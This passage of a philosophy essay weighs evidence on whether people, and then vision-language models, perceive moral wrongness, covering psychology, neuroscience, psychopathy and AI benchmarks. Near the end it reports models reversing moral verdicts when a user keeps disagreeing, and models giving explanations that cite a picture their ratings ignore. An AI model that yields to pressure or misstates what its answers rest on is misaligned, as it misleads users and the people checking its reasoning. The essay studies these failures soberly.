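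De Freitas and Alvarez (2018) used illusions of causality in *Your Visual System Provides All the Information You Need to Make Moral Judgments About Generic Visual Events*. They showed people simple animations of a car collision that ends with someone injured. Viewers could see one car as causing what happened next or as having nothing to do with it. Other movements on the screen, which were irrelevant to the accident, could make the collision look causal, and these movements also changed viewers' moral judgements about it, apparently without the viewers realizing. Small changes in the timing of the movements altered the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers disrupted the way viewers processed motion.

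This is good evidence that vision can supply a base property, since whether a driver is to blame for an injury depends partly on whether he caused it. It also shows that a moral judgement can go wrong because of a visual illusion rather than a false belief about cars or blame. But the paper's title is too strong, because the viewers relied on vision to judge which car caused the injury but already believed that it is bad to injure people. De Freitas and Alvarez measured judgements, so their results don't show whether the driver's act *looked* wrong or whether the viewers felt anything about it.

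People can also tell very quickly who is acting on whom. In *Getting the Gist of Events*, Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell (2013) flashed photographs of one person doing something to another, such as kicking or pushing. Even when a mask replaced the photograph after 37 milliseconds, viewers did better than chance at identifying the action and who was doing it. They relied partly on posture, and were less accurate when the person acting didn't have outstretched arms or legs.

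In a later study, Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2018) asked participants only to find the man or the woman in each picture. Participants were slower when the person they were looking for acted in one picture and was acted on in the next, which suggests that they noticed these roles even though the task didn't require it.

These abilities would be useful to the playground supervisor, who has to see which boy is on top before she can see that he is bullying the other. But they aren't enough to tell right from wrong. A woman who pushes a man into the road may have the same posture as one who pushes him out of the path of a bus, and at a glance you would see one person pushing another in both cases. The experiments didn't measure emotion, but viewers probably felt little about dozens of staged photographs shown so briefly. The experiments therefore make it likely that people can perceive these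 base properties without emotion, which even an emotional intuitionist can accept.

Work on causation also suggests how we could test whether vision represents wrongness. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank, the bank seems to drift upwards, because your visual system has adapted to the falling water. In *Visual Adaptation of the Perception of Causality*, Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013) found a similar effect for pushing. After people had watched one disc push another many times, an ambiguous collision was less likely to look like a push, but only if it appeared in the same part of their visual field. A change of mind about what counts as pushing would have affected collisions everywhere, so the result is strong evidence that vision itself represents causation.

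We could look for the same pattern with wrongness by showing people hundreds of cruel acts on the left of a screen and then a borderline act on the left or the right. A general shift in their moral standards wouldn't be enough, because standards can shift without any change in how wrong acts look. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) found that when clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people started to reject proposals they would earlier have approved, though they were only reading them. An effect confined to one side of the screen would be much harder to explain by a shift in standards, but the experimenters would have to make sure that vision had adapted to the wrongness and not just to raised fists or screaming faces. Nobody seems to have found such an effect.

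### The timing of brain responses

Electrodes on the scalp can show when the brain starts to respond differently to two kinds of picture. In *The Speed of Morality*, Decety and Cacioppo (2012) recorded brain activity while people watched short scenes in which one person harms another intentionally or by accident. The responses first differed after 62 milliseconds, in a region at the side of the brain that helps us understand other people's actions. Intentional harm then produced responses in or near the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, at 122 milliseconds, and in a frontal region linked to valuation at 182 milliseconds. Decety and Cacioppo concluded that we process intention first, and that emotion then alerts us to the moral importance of the situation before we judge it.

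We would expect this order if the causal version of the exclusivity claim were true, but it supports the claim only weakly. Signals from the eyes take roughly 50 milliseconds to reach the visual cortex, so viewers had almost no time to work out what someone in a new picture intends before the earliest difference appeared. That difference may reflect the postures in the pictures, or what viewers expected from the start of the scene. Activity deep in the brain is also hard to locate from electrodes on the scalp. The amygdala responds to many things that are new or important, so activity there doesn't show that a viewer felt horror or anything else.

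Other researchers interpret early responses similarly. According to *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (2026), they usually take a response at about 200 milliseconds to reflect affect and attention, and later responses to reflect evaluation. Some direct support comes from an earlier experiment on moral dilemmas, described in *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (2017), in which the response at 200 milliseconds was larger when people rated their decision as more unpleasant. But an unpleasant dilemma probably also gets more attention, which could explain the larger response.

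Recordings made during the moral-word task suggest a later effect. Responses to words and non-words differed after about 200 milliseconds, and responses to moral and non-moral words differed 100 milliseconds later. This suggests that a word's moral meaning affects the brain's response once the brain has begun to treat the letters as a word. By contrast, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025) reports a difference between morally charged and neutral words at about 200 milliseconds, as well as a later one. Both findings concern words, so they don't establish when someone watching an act would perceive that it was wrong.

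Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, showed twenty students in China pictures of people helping or harming others. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds behind a cross at the centre of the screen, which the students watched for small changes. In some blocks, most of the pictures showed helping and a few showed harm, and in others it was the reverse. This let them compare the brain's response to the same pictures when they were rare and when they were common. Between 100 and 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, harmful pictures produced a stronger response when they were rare, but helpful ones did not. The result was the same when the students had to attend to the pictures to spot a house or a forest among them. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, both kinds of picture produced a stronger response when they were rare.

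The comparison is clever because it uses the same picture, so differences in colour or shape can't explain the result. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the brain may have been responding to injury, threat or unpleasantness. The experiment didn't include photographs of people hurt in accidents, which would have helped to separate these from wrongness. Sun and colleagues also chose which electrodes and time periods to analyse after looking at the average responses, which can make an effect look larger than it is. They mention an earlier experiment by Yoder and Decety in which *good* actions produced the larger early responses, so even the direction of the effect is unsettled.

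The students rated both kinds of picture as about equally arousing, so arousal is less likely to explain the result. But the result isn't evidence of calm perception, because they rated both kinds as more arousing than pictures of a house and a forest. In a separate study, Sun and colleagues varied how arousing the pictures were. They found signs that the brain detects emotional and moral information early and that emotion affects moral processing later. This counts against the causal version only if the finding holds up and the early response is to wrongness, not just to harm.

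Timing could count against the causal version if a measure of perceiving wrongness reliably changed before a measure of emotion, but researchers have no accepted measure of perceiving wrongness yet. The constitutive version is even harder to test this way, because two states that begin together may still be different states. The developmental version implies nothing about timing on the scale of milliseconds.

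### Infants who watch helpers and hinderers

Babies have had little time to learn moral principles, so a preference for kindness in the first year would be hard to explain as an inference from them. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

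Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They included 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Some watched the climber, and the others watched characters push an inanimate object. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The preference may be much weaker than the first study suggested, appear later, or not exist. The replication tested only the hill scene, so it doesn't count directly against other evidence about infants, such as the surprise reaction at fifteen months that McGrath mentions.

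Even a reliable preference would show only that babies *like* helpers. A baby could reach for the helper because helping looks good, because the sight of it is pleasant, or because the baby expects to be helped too. The first explanation would fit Preston Werner's suggestion that the perceptual system evolved to represent some things as attractive on its own, and the second would fit the view that moral perception grows out of emotion. We can't tell from the baby's choice which explanation is right, so experimenters would also need to measure the baby's emotional reactions while the characters were still on the hill.

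## Evidence from people with reduced emotion

In *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016), Preston Werner argues that most of us perceive badness. He compares us with people who, according to psychological research, understand what others think and feel but hardly share those feelings. He calls them "emotionally empathetic dysfunctional individuals". One of them could tell that Harman's burning cat was in agony without being moved by it.

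### Werner's two onlookers

A phenomenal contrast argument compares two experiences of one scene and explains the difference by what each represents. Susanna Siegel uses such arguments to show that vision represents high-level properties. For example, pine trees seem to look different once you have learned to recognize them, perhaps because your vision now represents them as pines.

Siegel's example involves one person before and after training, but Werner compares two people. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they both see a father hug his child. One feels a warm glow and the other feels nothing. Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, reconstructs the argument for the burning cat, roughly as follows:

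1. The two onlookers have different overall experiences of the burning.
2. The best explanation is that their *perceptual* experiences differ, and not just the thoughts and feelings that go with them.
3. If their perceptual experiences differ, they represent different properties.
4. They represent the same non-moral properties, so only the typical onlooker's perceptual experience represents the act as bad.

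Werner assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know some of them. He rejects four other explanations of the contrast. One is that only the typical onlooker believes the burning is wrong. Werner replies that the unempathetic onlooker might have learned to believe this too, and the two onlookers' experiences would still differ. He gives much the same reply to the explanation that only the typical onlooker wants the cat's suffering to end.

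Reiland replies that Werner has missed the simplest explanation, which is that one onlooker feels empathy and the other doesn't. Empathy feels like something, so it would make their overall experiences differ even if they saw exactly the same things. According to Reiland, Werner considers feelings only as raw sensations that aren't about anything, and rejects this explanation because emotions are about things. But a feeling can be about the cat without being part of what anyone sees. This reply seems right, so the second step needs more support than Werner gives it.

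Even if the argument worked, it would be an odd way to defend calm moral perception. The unempathetic onlooker understands the cat's pain and lacks only the emotional response. If that lack stops him from perceiving the badness, perceiving it apparently depends on emotion. The constitutive version of the exclusivity claim would still be false, because the typical onlooker's vision would represent the badness, and her empathy would be a separate state. But the argument would support either the causal or the developmental version. We couldn't tell which, because the unempathetic onlooker, like Barney, may have missed years of emotional learning as well as the emotion he would otherwise feel now.

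The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that the unempathetic onlooker perceives the badness but doesn't respond to it. If he had never had the relevant emotions, he would be a counterexample to all three versions. His coldness can't show that he perceives nothing bad, because we would expect it whether or not he perceived the badness.

### Väyrynen's rival explanation

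Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, explains the contrast without supposing that anyone's vision represents badness. His onlookers are Norma, who is revolted by the burning, and Alex, who isn't. They attend to the same things, see the same non-moral features, and both come to think of the burning as bad. It strikes Norma as bad immediately, while Alex has to figure it out from the cat's cries and the moral norms he has learned.

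Väyrynen thinks Norma makes a habitual inference too, but doesn't notice it. The moral beliefs behind it have also shaped her emotions, so her revulsion comes at the same moment as the inference, and the two seem to her like a single experience.

Väyrynen supports this with the case of Marie, a physicist like the one in Harman's example, who "just sees" a proton when she looks at a vapour trail. Her response is reliable, she wouldn't easily have had it without a proton there, and it leads directly to a belief. Norma's response to badness can have all three features. But a practised judgement would have these features too, so they don't show that Marie's vision represents protons. For the same reason, they don't show that Norma's vision represents badness.

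In Väyrynen's next example, Greg, a winemaker, tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness itself. But Greg's verdict is sometimes unusually quick, and Michael's is sometimes slow. Väyrynen thinks they have the same ability and differ mainly in how immediate their verdicts feel and how closely their pleasure is connected to the taste.

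Väyrynen also argues that his account is more unified because, like Hutton's and Wodak's, it covers wrongs that we only read about or imagine.

The comparison with Marie is the best of these arguments, because it shows how little we can conclude from the speed and reliability of a response. The wine example is weaker, because if Greg and Michael have the same ability, both may taste the fineness. McGrath's reply about the scarlet letter also applies to the argument from unity, since being able to learn something by reading doesn't show that nobody perceives it. Väyrynen fairly says that we should assess each high-level property separately. Visual adaptation provides evidence that we perceive causation, but there is no such evidence for wrongness.

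Väyrynen also considers people who can't shake off a moral impression. A utilitarian who has calculated that burning the cat is justified might still find that it strikes him as wrong, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Väyrynen answers that emotions and habits of thought can be just as persistent. He adds that we usually check a suspected illusion by looking again or measuring, but check a moral impression by imagining another point of view or searching for something we overlooked. The playground supervisor does look again, to see whether the smaller boy's smile is genuine, but she is checking a base property.

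Alex is slower than Norma to recognize cruelty, and he is also unmoved by it. Suppose that he spends twenty years as an animal welfare inspector and now recognizes cruelty as quickly as she does. The main remaining difference is her revulsion, which Reiland's reply explains. Together, the two replies leave nothing for perceived badness to explain in Werner's case. This defeats his argument but doesn't show that nobody perceives badness. Väyrynen claims only that we have yet to see good reasons to think that anyone does.

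Väyrynen's explanation also gives no special support to emotion, because a calm person could make the same habitual step from the cat's pain to its badness. If he is right, horror doesn't let us perceive wrongness unless emotions are themselves a kind of perception, which he says we shouldn't assume.

### Psychopathy and the rules of the classroom

Psychopaths are the real people who most resemble Werner's unempathetic onlooker. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) describes them as typically callous, manipulative and impulsive, with little guilt or remorse and an inflated sense of their own importance. Researchers usually identify them using Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores personality and past offences. Most of those studied are men in prison.

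Many of these studies use a task that grew out of Elliot Turiel's research on children. Participants judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers have used this distinction between moral and conventional rules in arguments about many topics, including whether psychopaths are morally responsible.

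James Blair (1995) gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* explains that the psychopaths were patients in psychiatric hospitals, legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. The psychopaths didn't distinguish the two kinds of rule in the usual way. Blair explains this by a lack of empathy, since someone who doesn't feel for victims may not see their suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say.

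But the psychopaths treated talking in class like hitting, and tended to say that no violation would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. If they didn't care about victims, we might expect the opposite mistake of treating hitting as merely against the rules. May mentions the suggestion that they were trying to show that they knew right from wrong, which patients hoping to be released have an obvious reason to do.

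Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive by telling 109 prisoners that the community regarded only half of the listed acts as moral violations, so calling everything wrong no longer helped. They then asked the prisoners which acts those were. Prisoners with higher total scores on the checklist did no worse than the others.

This result is good evidence against the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions, but it doesn't show that emotion is irrelevant. Two parts of the checklist did predict worse performance, and one of them measures emotional deficits such as a lack of guilt and empathy. That part is more relevant to the exclusivity claim than the total, which also counts traits such as impulsiveness. In addition, the prisoners had to say what *other people* regard as moral violations, which someone could know without seeing anything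 wrong with the acts. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some people said whether they found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both people's own standards and their understanding of society's.

It is also doubtful that the task measures moral understanding. May cites a study by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which most participants thought physical abuse in military training was very bad only if government policy prohibited it. In an example from Heidi Maibom, a group allows people to speak only while holding a stick. The rule depends entirely on whoever made it, yet someone who keeps interrupting may be doing wrong. A person could therefore do badly on the task and still be able to perceive wrongness.

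Experiments with moral dilemmas are no more decisive. Most people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a train to save five others, and in several studies, psychopaths mostly agreed. In one, Andrea Glenn and colleagues found less activity than usual in the amygdala but no difference in judgement. Yet Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found a difference between psychopathic prisoners and others. *Rational, emotional, or both?* plausibly suggests that the results conflict because the four parts of the checklist are related to moral decisions in opposing ways, so two people with the same total score could answer quite differently. The wording of the question may also matter. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found a difference in what people said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable.

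### Reading about a wrong and seeing one

Most of these experiments used written descriptions, so they tested judgement rather than perception. Someone who reads that one child hit another and made him cry doesn't have to notice the base properties, because the description states them. On a playground, the same person would have to see that a boy's smile was stiff and that he was looking for a way out.

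May cites Abigail Marsh and James Blair's review of 20 studies, which found that people with psychopathy and related disorders have difficulty recognizing sad and fearful faces. This complicates Werner's argument, which requires both onlookers to perceive the same non-moral properties. If a real psychopath doesn't see anything wrong with a scuffle, he may have missed the boy's fear. Emotion might then help people perceive the *base properties* without being needed for the further step of perceiving that the act is wrong.

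*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. The researchers therefore asked members of the public about causing fear separately from causing physical harm, and found that psychopathic traits affected their judgements. This suggests that earlier studies missed some moral difficulties. But the participants were still making judgements, and a person who finds it acceptable to frighten others may just have different standards.

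In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, Denham (2011) considers Iris Murdoch's claim that we can see moral situations reliably and accurately only if we are morally responsive to them. On this view, a psychopath might answer a questionnaire well and still be a poor moral observer. This may be true, but we can't establish it from how psychopaths behave. May retells Hare's story of a burglar who beat an old man for screaming, lay down to rest in the man's house and woke to find the police there. Perhaps the burglar didn't see that he had done wrong, or saw it and didn't care. Falling asleep at the scene was also very foolish, so his trouble wasn't only a lack of feeling for other people.

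A fairer test would show people films of playground scuffles and ask, for each film, whether the smaller boy was frightened and whether anyone was doing wrong. If people with little empathy answered only the first question correctly, they would be missing something beyond the base properties. If they answered both correctly, we would still need to know whether they had inferred the second answer from the first.

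### Losing emotion in adulthood

Psychopathy develops early in life, so studying it can't show whether an experienced observer still needs emotion. People who suffer brain damage as adults provide better evidence. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps people use their feelings to make decisions. People who suffer damage there as adults often make reckless or inconsiderate choices, although they seem to know what their options are. They had ordinary emotions when they were learning right from wrong, so they resemble Mr Jaded more than Barney.

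May cites Adina Roskies for the view that such damage mainly affects motivation and leaves moral judgement largely intact. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found an exception when they gave written dilemmas to six patients with this damage. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several, but their judgements about less difficult cases were normal. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern, as did Mario Mendez and colleagues in patients with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often blunts emotion.

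One explanation is that the patients felt too little horror at the idea of pushing someone to his death. But May points out that blunted emotion might also make them pay less attention to morally relevant information. And even if horror normally leads people to condemn the pushing, the patients could still make most moral judgements. The results therefore suggest that emotion affects some moral judgements, but they don't suggest that all moral judgements need it.

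This counts against the view that emotion has to produce each moral *judgement*, but less against the causal version of the exclusivity claim, which is about perception. A patient who condemns theft in a written story may be applying a principle he learned before his injury. To refute the causal version, we would need patients who recognized wrongs in front of them as well as they did before their injury, and evidence that they weren't inferring that the acts were wrong or relying on their remaining emotion.

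Damage in infancy seems to have wider effects. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were sixteen months old. They behaved badly and, unlike patients injured as adults, also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. We would expect this if people need emotion to learn about morality but can later manage without it. But the study described only two people, and the damaged areas do more than support emotion. Both people may have had trouble learning from the consequences of their actions, which would affect much else besides morality.

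### May's case for a limited role

May similarly distinguishes learning from mature judgement. He thinks emotion may be necessary for normal moral development and motivation, but that we have no good evidence that feelings are necessary for mature moral judgement. Besides the evidence from patients, he argues that if feelings drive moral judgement, it should be possible to change people's verdicts by changing how they feel.

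Psychologists have made people disgusted, for instance by seating them at a filthy desk, and then asked them to judge acts unrelated to the mess. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 51 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Disgust made judgements harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect disappeared in the unpublished experiments. This is strong evidence that stray disgust has little influence on moral judgement. But horror at the burning of the cat is a response to the act itself, and an emotional intuitionist wouldn't expect disgust at a dirty desk to reveal anything about that act.

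According to May, emotion is important in childhood because children can't attend to everything and have to start learning about other people before they can speak or reason well. Emotion quickly directs their attention to things that matter, such as another child's tears. A child with little compassion or guilt would miss many lessons about other people.

Psychopaths also differ from others in ways that aren't emotional. They are easily distracted, learn poorly from punishment and overestimate their own abilities. May thinks these problems could explain much of their moral difficulty. Shaun Nichols has compared psychopaths with children with autism, many of whom distinguish moral from conventional rules although they find it hard to understand other people's emotions. This suggests that caring about distress matters more than understanding it. The comparison is useful, but it would be more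 convincing if psychopaths had no other problems with learning.

May's account gives less support to the developmental version than it appears to. If emotion matters in childhood because it directs attention, something else might direct attention equally well. For example, a patient parent could keep pointing out when other children were upset. This would probably be a slow and unreliable way to bring up a child, but according to the developmental version it can't work at all.

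May's view also offers little support for calm moral perception. He thinks many quick moral intuitions are unconscious inferences, so the experienced patient and the experienced teacher would both be reasoning. Hutton could accept this about them and still say that moral *experiences* are emotions.

### Emotion that is reduced, absent or hard to identify

The people in these studies have less emotion than others, but they still have some. A high score on the psychopathy checklist is compatible with anger, fear and pleasure, and patients with blunted emotions may still feel some concern. A defender of the constitutive version can therefore say that a faint emotion was enough for moral perception. Moral perception needn't get steadily worse as emotions weaken, just as you can still read by a fairly dim lamp.

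Alexithymia is a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian preferences in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) found that people with more of this trait were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. They attributed this to weaker concern for the victim, so alexithymia may involve reduced emotion as well as poor awareness of it. But either can occur without the other. At the sight of a frightened child, one person may feel little, while another has a racing heart and a strong urge to help but can't say what he is feeling.

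Only the first of them resembles someone without emotion. The second may have the kind of unnoticed emotion that Hutton suspects in Mr Jaded. So before we accept Mr Jaded's report that rudeness no longer bothers him, we should find out how well he recognizes his emotions in other situations. If he regularly overlooks anger that his colleagues can see in his face, his report about the classroom is very weak evidence.

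## Whether artificial systems can perceive moral properties

Everyone in those studies still had some emotion. A computer program that judges pictures may have none, so if it could perceive that an act is wrong, it might be a clearer counterexample to the exclusivity claim than any human. The obvious candidates are vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Researchers have shown them thousands of pictures of people behaving well and badly and compared their answers with human ones.

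### From a picture to a verdict

Ye points out in *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024) that, to a computer, a picture is only a collection of numbers arranged by height, width and colour. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects what the square shows and how it fits with the rest of the picture. The encoder learned to do this from a vast number of captioned pictures. A further step puts these lists into the same form as the words of the user's question. A language model then produces the reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, usually with further training on replies that people preferred.

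When a model replies that an act is wrong, the verdict may partly reflect captions, what people have written about right and wrong, and the preferences of the people who rated earlier replies. We can't tell from the reply alone which of these mattered.

### What researchers have measured

Crone and colleagues published the Socio-Moral Image Database in 2018. According to *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), it contains 2,941 images annotated by 2,716 people. An image counts as morally bad if its average rating is below 2.5 and as good if the average is above 3.5. The same paper used these ratings to adapt CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to classify pictures outside the database as well. *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) also used CLIP. It reports good results for scenes of real-life violence but scores of only 0.51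 to 0.59 for photographs from the database, and suggests that violent pictures are easier to classify because they centre on an action.

Later tests ask a model to judge what someone in a picture is doing. M3oralBench, from 2024, uses AI-generated scenes in which a character speaks through a speech bubble. The model has to decide whether the behaviour is morally wrong, and guessing would be right half the time. *REVAL* (2025) reports scores of 73% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while many freely available models scored close to 50%. The benchmark has since become MM-MoralBench, which has 1,160 scenes and tests newer models. In the updated results in *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-5 scores 77%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 69.5%, lower than its predecessor's score.

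Each wrong scene in this benchmark is paired with an acceptable one that has the same picture but a different speech bubble. A high score therefore shows that a model can combine words with a setting, but not that it can tell from the picture alone that an act is wrong.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, test more directly whether the picture makes a difference. They paired 8,444 generated pictures with 21,977 short descriptions of actions, several to a picture. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they had relied on the text, the picture or both. One picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. People who saw it rated accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger as neutral, though the action may sound dangerous from the description alone. They didn't need the picture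 to object to pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle.

Park and colleagues then asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate the same actions. They looked at pairs of actions that shared a picture and had average human ratings at least a point apart. The models ordered between 53% and 62% of these pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A human rater, judged against the other two, ordered 72% correctly. Every model scored about 94% on a more common measure of overall ranking, so a model can score well on that measure while doing little better than chance at comparing two actions in the same setting.

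The models also seemed to make little use of the pictures. When people had relied on the picture, between 54% and 79% of the models' written explanations rested on the text alone or on no clear evidence. Park and colleagues classified these explanations with another model, which agreed with human classifiers only 71.5% of the time. But they also tested reliance on the picture more directly by replacing it with a grey patch, and a model often gave the same rating as before, even if its explanation had cited the picture.

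In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts change when details that shouldn't affect them are altered. They tested 23 freely available models on Moralise, a set of real images that people have labelled as morally wrong or not. On average, the changes reversed 40% of the models' verdicts. Changes to the conversation, such as having the user keep disagreeing, had the largest effects. Adding a tick or a cross to the picture reversed about one verdict in eight.

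The ticks and crosses are the most revealing of these changes, because a tick carries no information about what the people in a photograph are doing to each other, whereas someone who keeps disagreeing with you may know something you don't. Still, a model that is never swayed need not be perceptive, since a model that called everything wrong would never change its verdict. Most of the models in these experiments already have newer versions, which may do better.

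### Wrongness, its usual signs and people's opinions

Suppose a future model's answers always match those of human raters. The model might be detecting wrongness, or only things that usually go with wrongness, such as raised fists and frightened faces. Or it might be predicting what the raters will say, as a pollster can predict an election without any view about who ought to win. All three processes would produce the same answers on ordinary test pictures.

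We can separate wrongness from its usual signs by choosing unusual scenes. A nurse who holds a screaming toddler still for an injection shows many signs of cruelty, while a smiling man who slips a pill into his date's drink shows hardly any.

Wrongness is harder to separate from opinion, because researchers score the models against opinion. Park and colleagues say they measure agreement with a particular group of English-speaking raters, not moral truth. The ratings also weren't wholly independent of models, because raters had to confirm or change any rating that differed from a model's by a point or more. They changed only 366 of the 5,284 ratings they reconsidered.

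If raters share a prejudice, a model that perceived the moral truth would score lower for disagreeing with them. Yan and colleagues found that most models did worst on violations of sanctity (the purity of the body or spirit), although people in an earlier study had judged these at least as harshly as any other kind. Yan and colleagues treat the difference as a fault in the models. For many scenes it probably is, but a model that did not condemn harmless but unusual sexual preferences would be right even if the raters condemned them.

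We could test whether a model is only predicting people's moral opinions by telling it that everyone in a certain town approves of the act it is about to see. If it can detect wrongness, it should predict that the townspeople will approve and still report that the act is wrong. Passing this test wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might be predicting what people elsewhere would say. But we could raise the same doubt about the playground supervisor who learned from an older colleague's corrections, and we don't conclude that she is only predicting her colleague's opinions, at least if she responds to the boy's misery in the right way. So we have to examine how a model arrives at its verdicts.

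### Contact with the scene

A variation on the bottle picture is a suitable test. A camera at a bus stop sends live pictures to a model. A woman sits slumped on the bench, flushed from the heat. An older man is pushing an open bottle against her mouth, although she has turned her head away and is trying to hold off his wrist. The model correctly replies that what he is doing to her is wrong.

Audi's theory requires causal contact with the scene, and so does any account on which perceiving wrongness means reliably detecting it through the senses. Emotional intuitionism doesn't, as the example of Wilma's horror at a novel shows. The bus-stop model easily meets Audi's causal requirement, because light from the man and the woman reaches the camera, the camera produces numbers, and the numbers affect the reply.

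Most benchmark pictures would not be suitable for testing moral perception. A generated image of someone pushing a bottle at other people doesn't record a real event, so there is no wrong to perceive, just as there was none in Faraci's example of a faked cat burning. Moralise is better in this respect because its images are real. Half of its 2,528 images have captions, and *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses only the 1,264 without captions to isolate what models get from the picture.

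Contact must also affect the verdict. If the model would have given the same verdict when shown a grey patch, its verdict did not depend on the woman at the bus stop. The models that Park and colleagues tested could often judge the action without the picture because a sentence described it. At the bus stop, the model has no such sentence and must rely on the picture or guess.

### A representation of wrongness

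Philosophers who accept the matching content constraint would also require the model's perceptual state to represent the act as wrong. Emotional intuitionists would agree that something must represent the act's wrongness, but they think an emotion does this. Neither McGrath's account nor Vance and Werner's attentional account requires perception to represent wrongness.

The word "wrong" in the model's reply is weak evidence that anything inside the model represents wrongness. To test for such a representation, researchers could record the model's internal activity while it processes scenes of theft, cruelty, deceit and neglect, and look for a pattern that all the wrong acts produce and similar innocent acts don't. Then they would suppress the pattern and show the model the bus stop scene again. If it still described the man, the woman and the bottle correctly but no longer called the act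 wrong, this would be good evidence that the pattern represents something beyond the base properties.

A pattern in the image encoder could be part of something like perception, while one that appeared only in the language model might be part of a later judgement. In either place, it might represent "people would condemn this" rather than wrongness.

Some philosophers doubt that these systems represent anything in the relevant sense. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, whether having such states depends on how we can interpret a system's behaviour or on its inner representations. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks that beliefs and similar states are functional states, and that many artificial systems already have them. Semler is mainly concerned with the states an agent needs to act intentionally, and a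 perceptual system may need less. A model could hardly keep describing bottles correctly if nothing inside it corresponded to a bottle.

To perceive *that* the act is wrong, the model would also need the concept of wrongness. According to *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025), having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it appropriately and accurately. For a moral concept, this plausibly includes telling moral rules from conventional ones. The model should be able to recognize, for example, that forcing the woman to drink would still be wrong if the bus company allowed it, whereas eating on the bus would then be fine. Strong models handle clear written cases very well. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 99.9% on a set of unambiguous written choices, so its 77% on scenes with pictures isn't due to simple ignorance of morality.

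### A response without inference

All the theories of moral perception require a response that isn't an inference. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bus-stop model first wrote that the woman had refused the bottle, added that it is wrong to force people to drink, and then drew its conclusion, it would have made an explicit inference. A model that answers immediately may still depend on premises it hasn't written down.

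Yan and colleagues describe a scene in which a man on a train says he will take the seat next to a woman. One model answered at once that he was doing nothing wrong. A version of the same model trained to reason first raised the possibility that he had bad intentions, went back and forth, and concluded that he was doing wrong. In the three reasoning models they examined, wrong answers came after longer reasoning than right ones. Difficult scenes might cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, so this isn't strong evidence that reasoning makes answers worse. But the train example does show that a model's immediate verdict can differ from its reasoned one.

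A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what its verdict depends on, as the grey patches showed. It would be better to remove a premise, as in the test for Mr Jaded. Researchers might try to suppress whatever in the model corresponds to the belief that forcing people to drink is wrong. If the model still gave the same verdict, the verdict probably didn't depend on that belief.

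A network probably doesn't store such a belief separately, though. What it has learned about ethics is spread over billions of connections that are also used for other things. In this respect, its immediate verdict is more like our recognition of a piano than a deduction from a principle. This makes a non-inferential response easier to accept in a model than in a calm adult, whom we already know to have moral beliefs. Being non-inferential doesn't make the verdict knowledge, because an automatic transition can be as ill-founded as a bad inference, as Faraci's case of Diane showed.

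### Sensitivity to why the act is wrong

Audi requires the sense of wrongness to respond to the features that make an act wrong. An account based only on reliability doesn't add this requirement, although a model that didn't respond to those features would be unlikely to stay reliable for long.

At the bus stop, the act is wrong because the man is forcing the woman to drink against her will. We could test whether the model's verdict depends on this by altering the picture one detail at a time. If the woman were reaching for the bottle, the model should no longer classify the act as wrong. Changing the colour of the bottle, the woman's race or the advertisement behind her should not affect the verdict.

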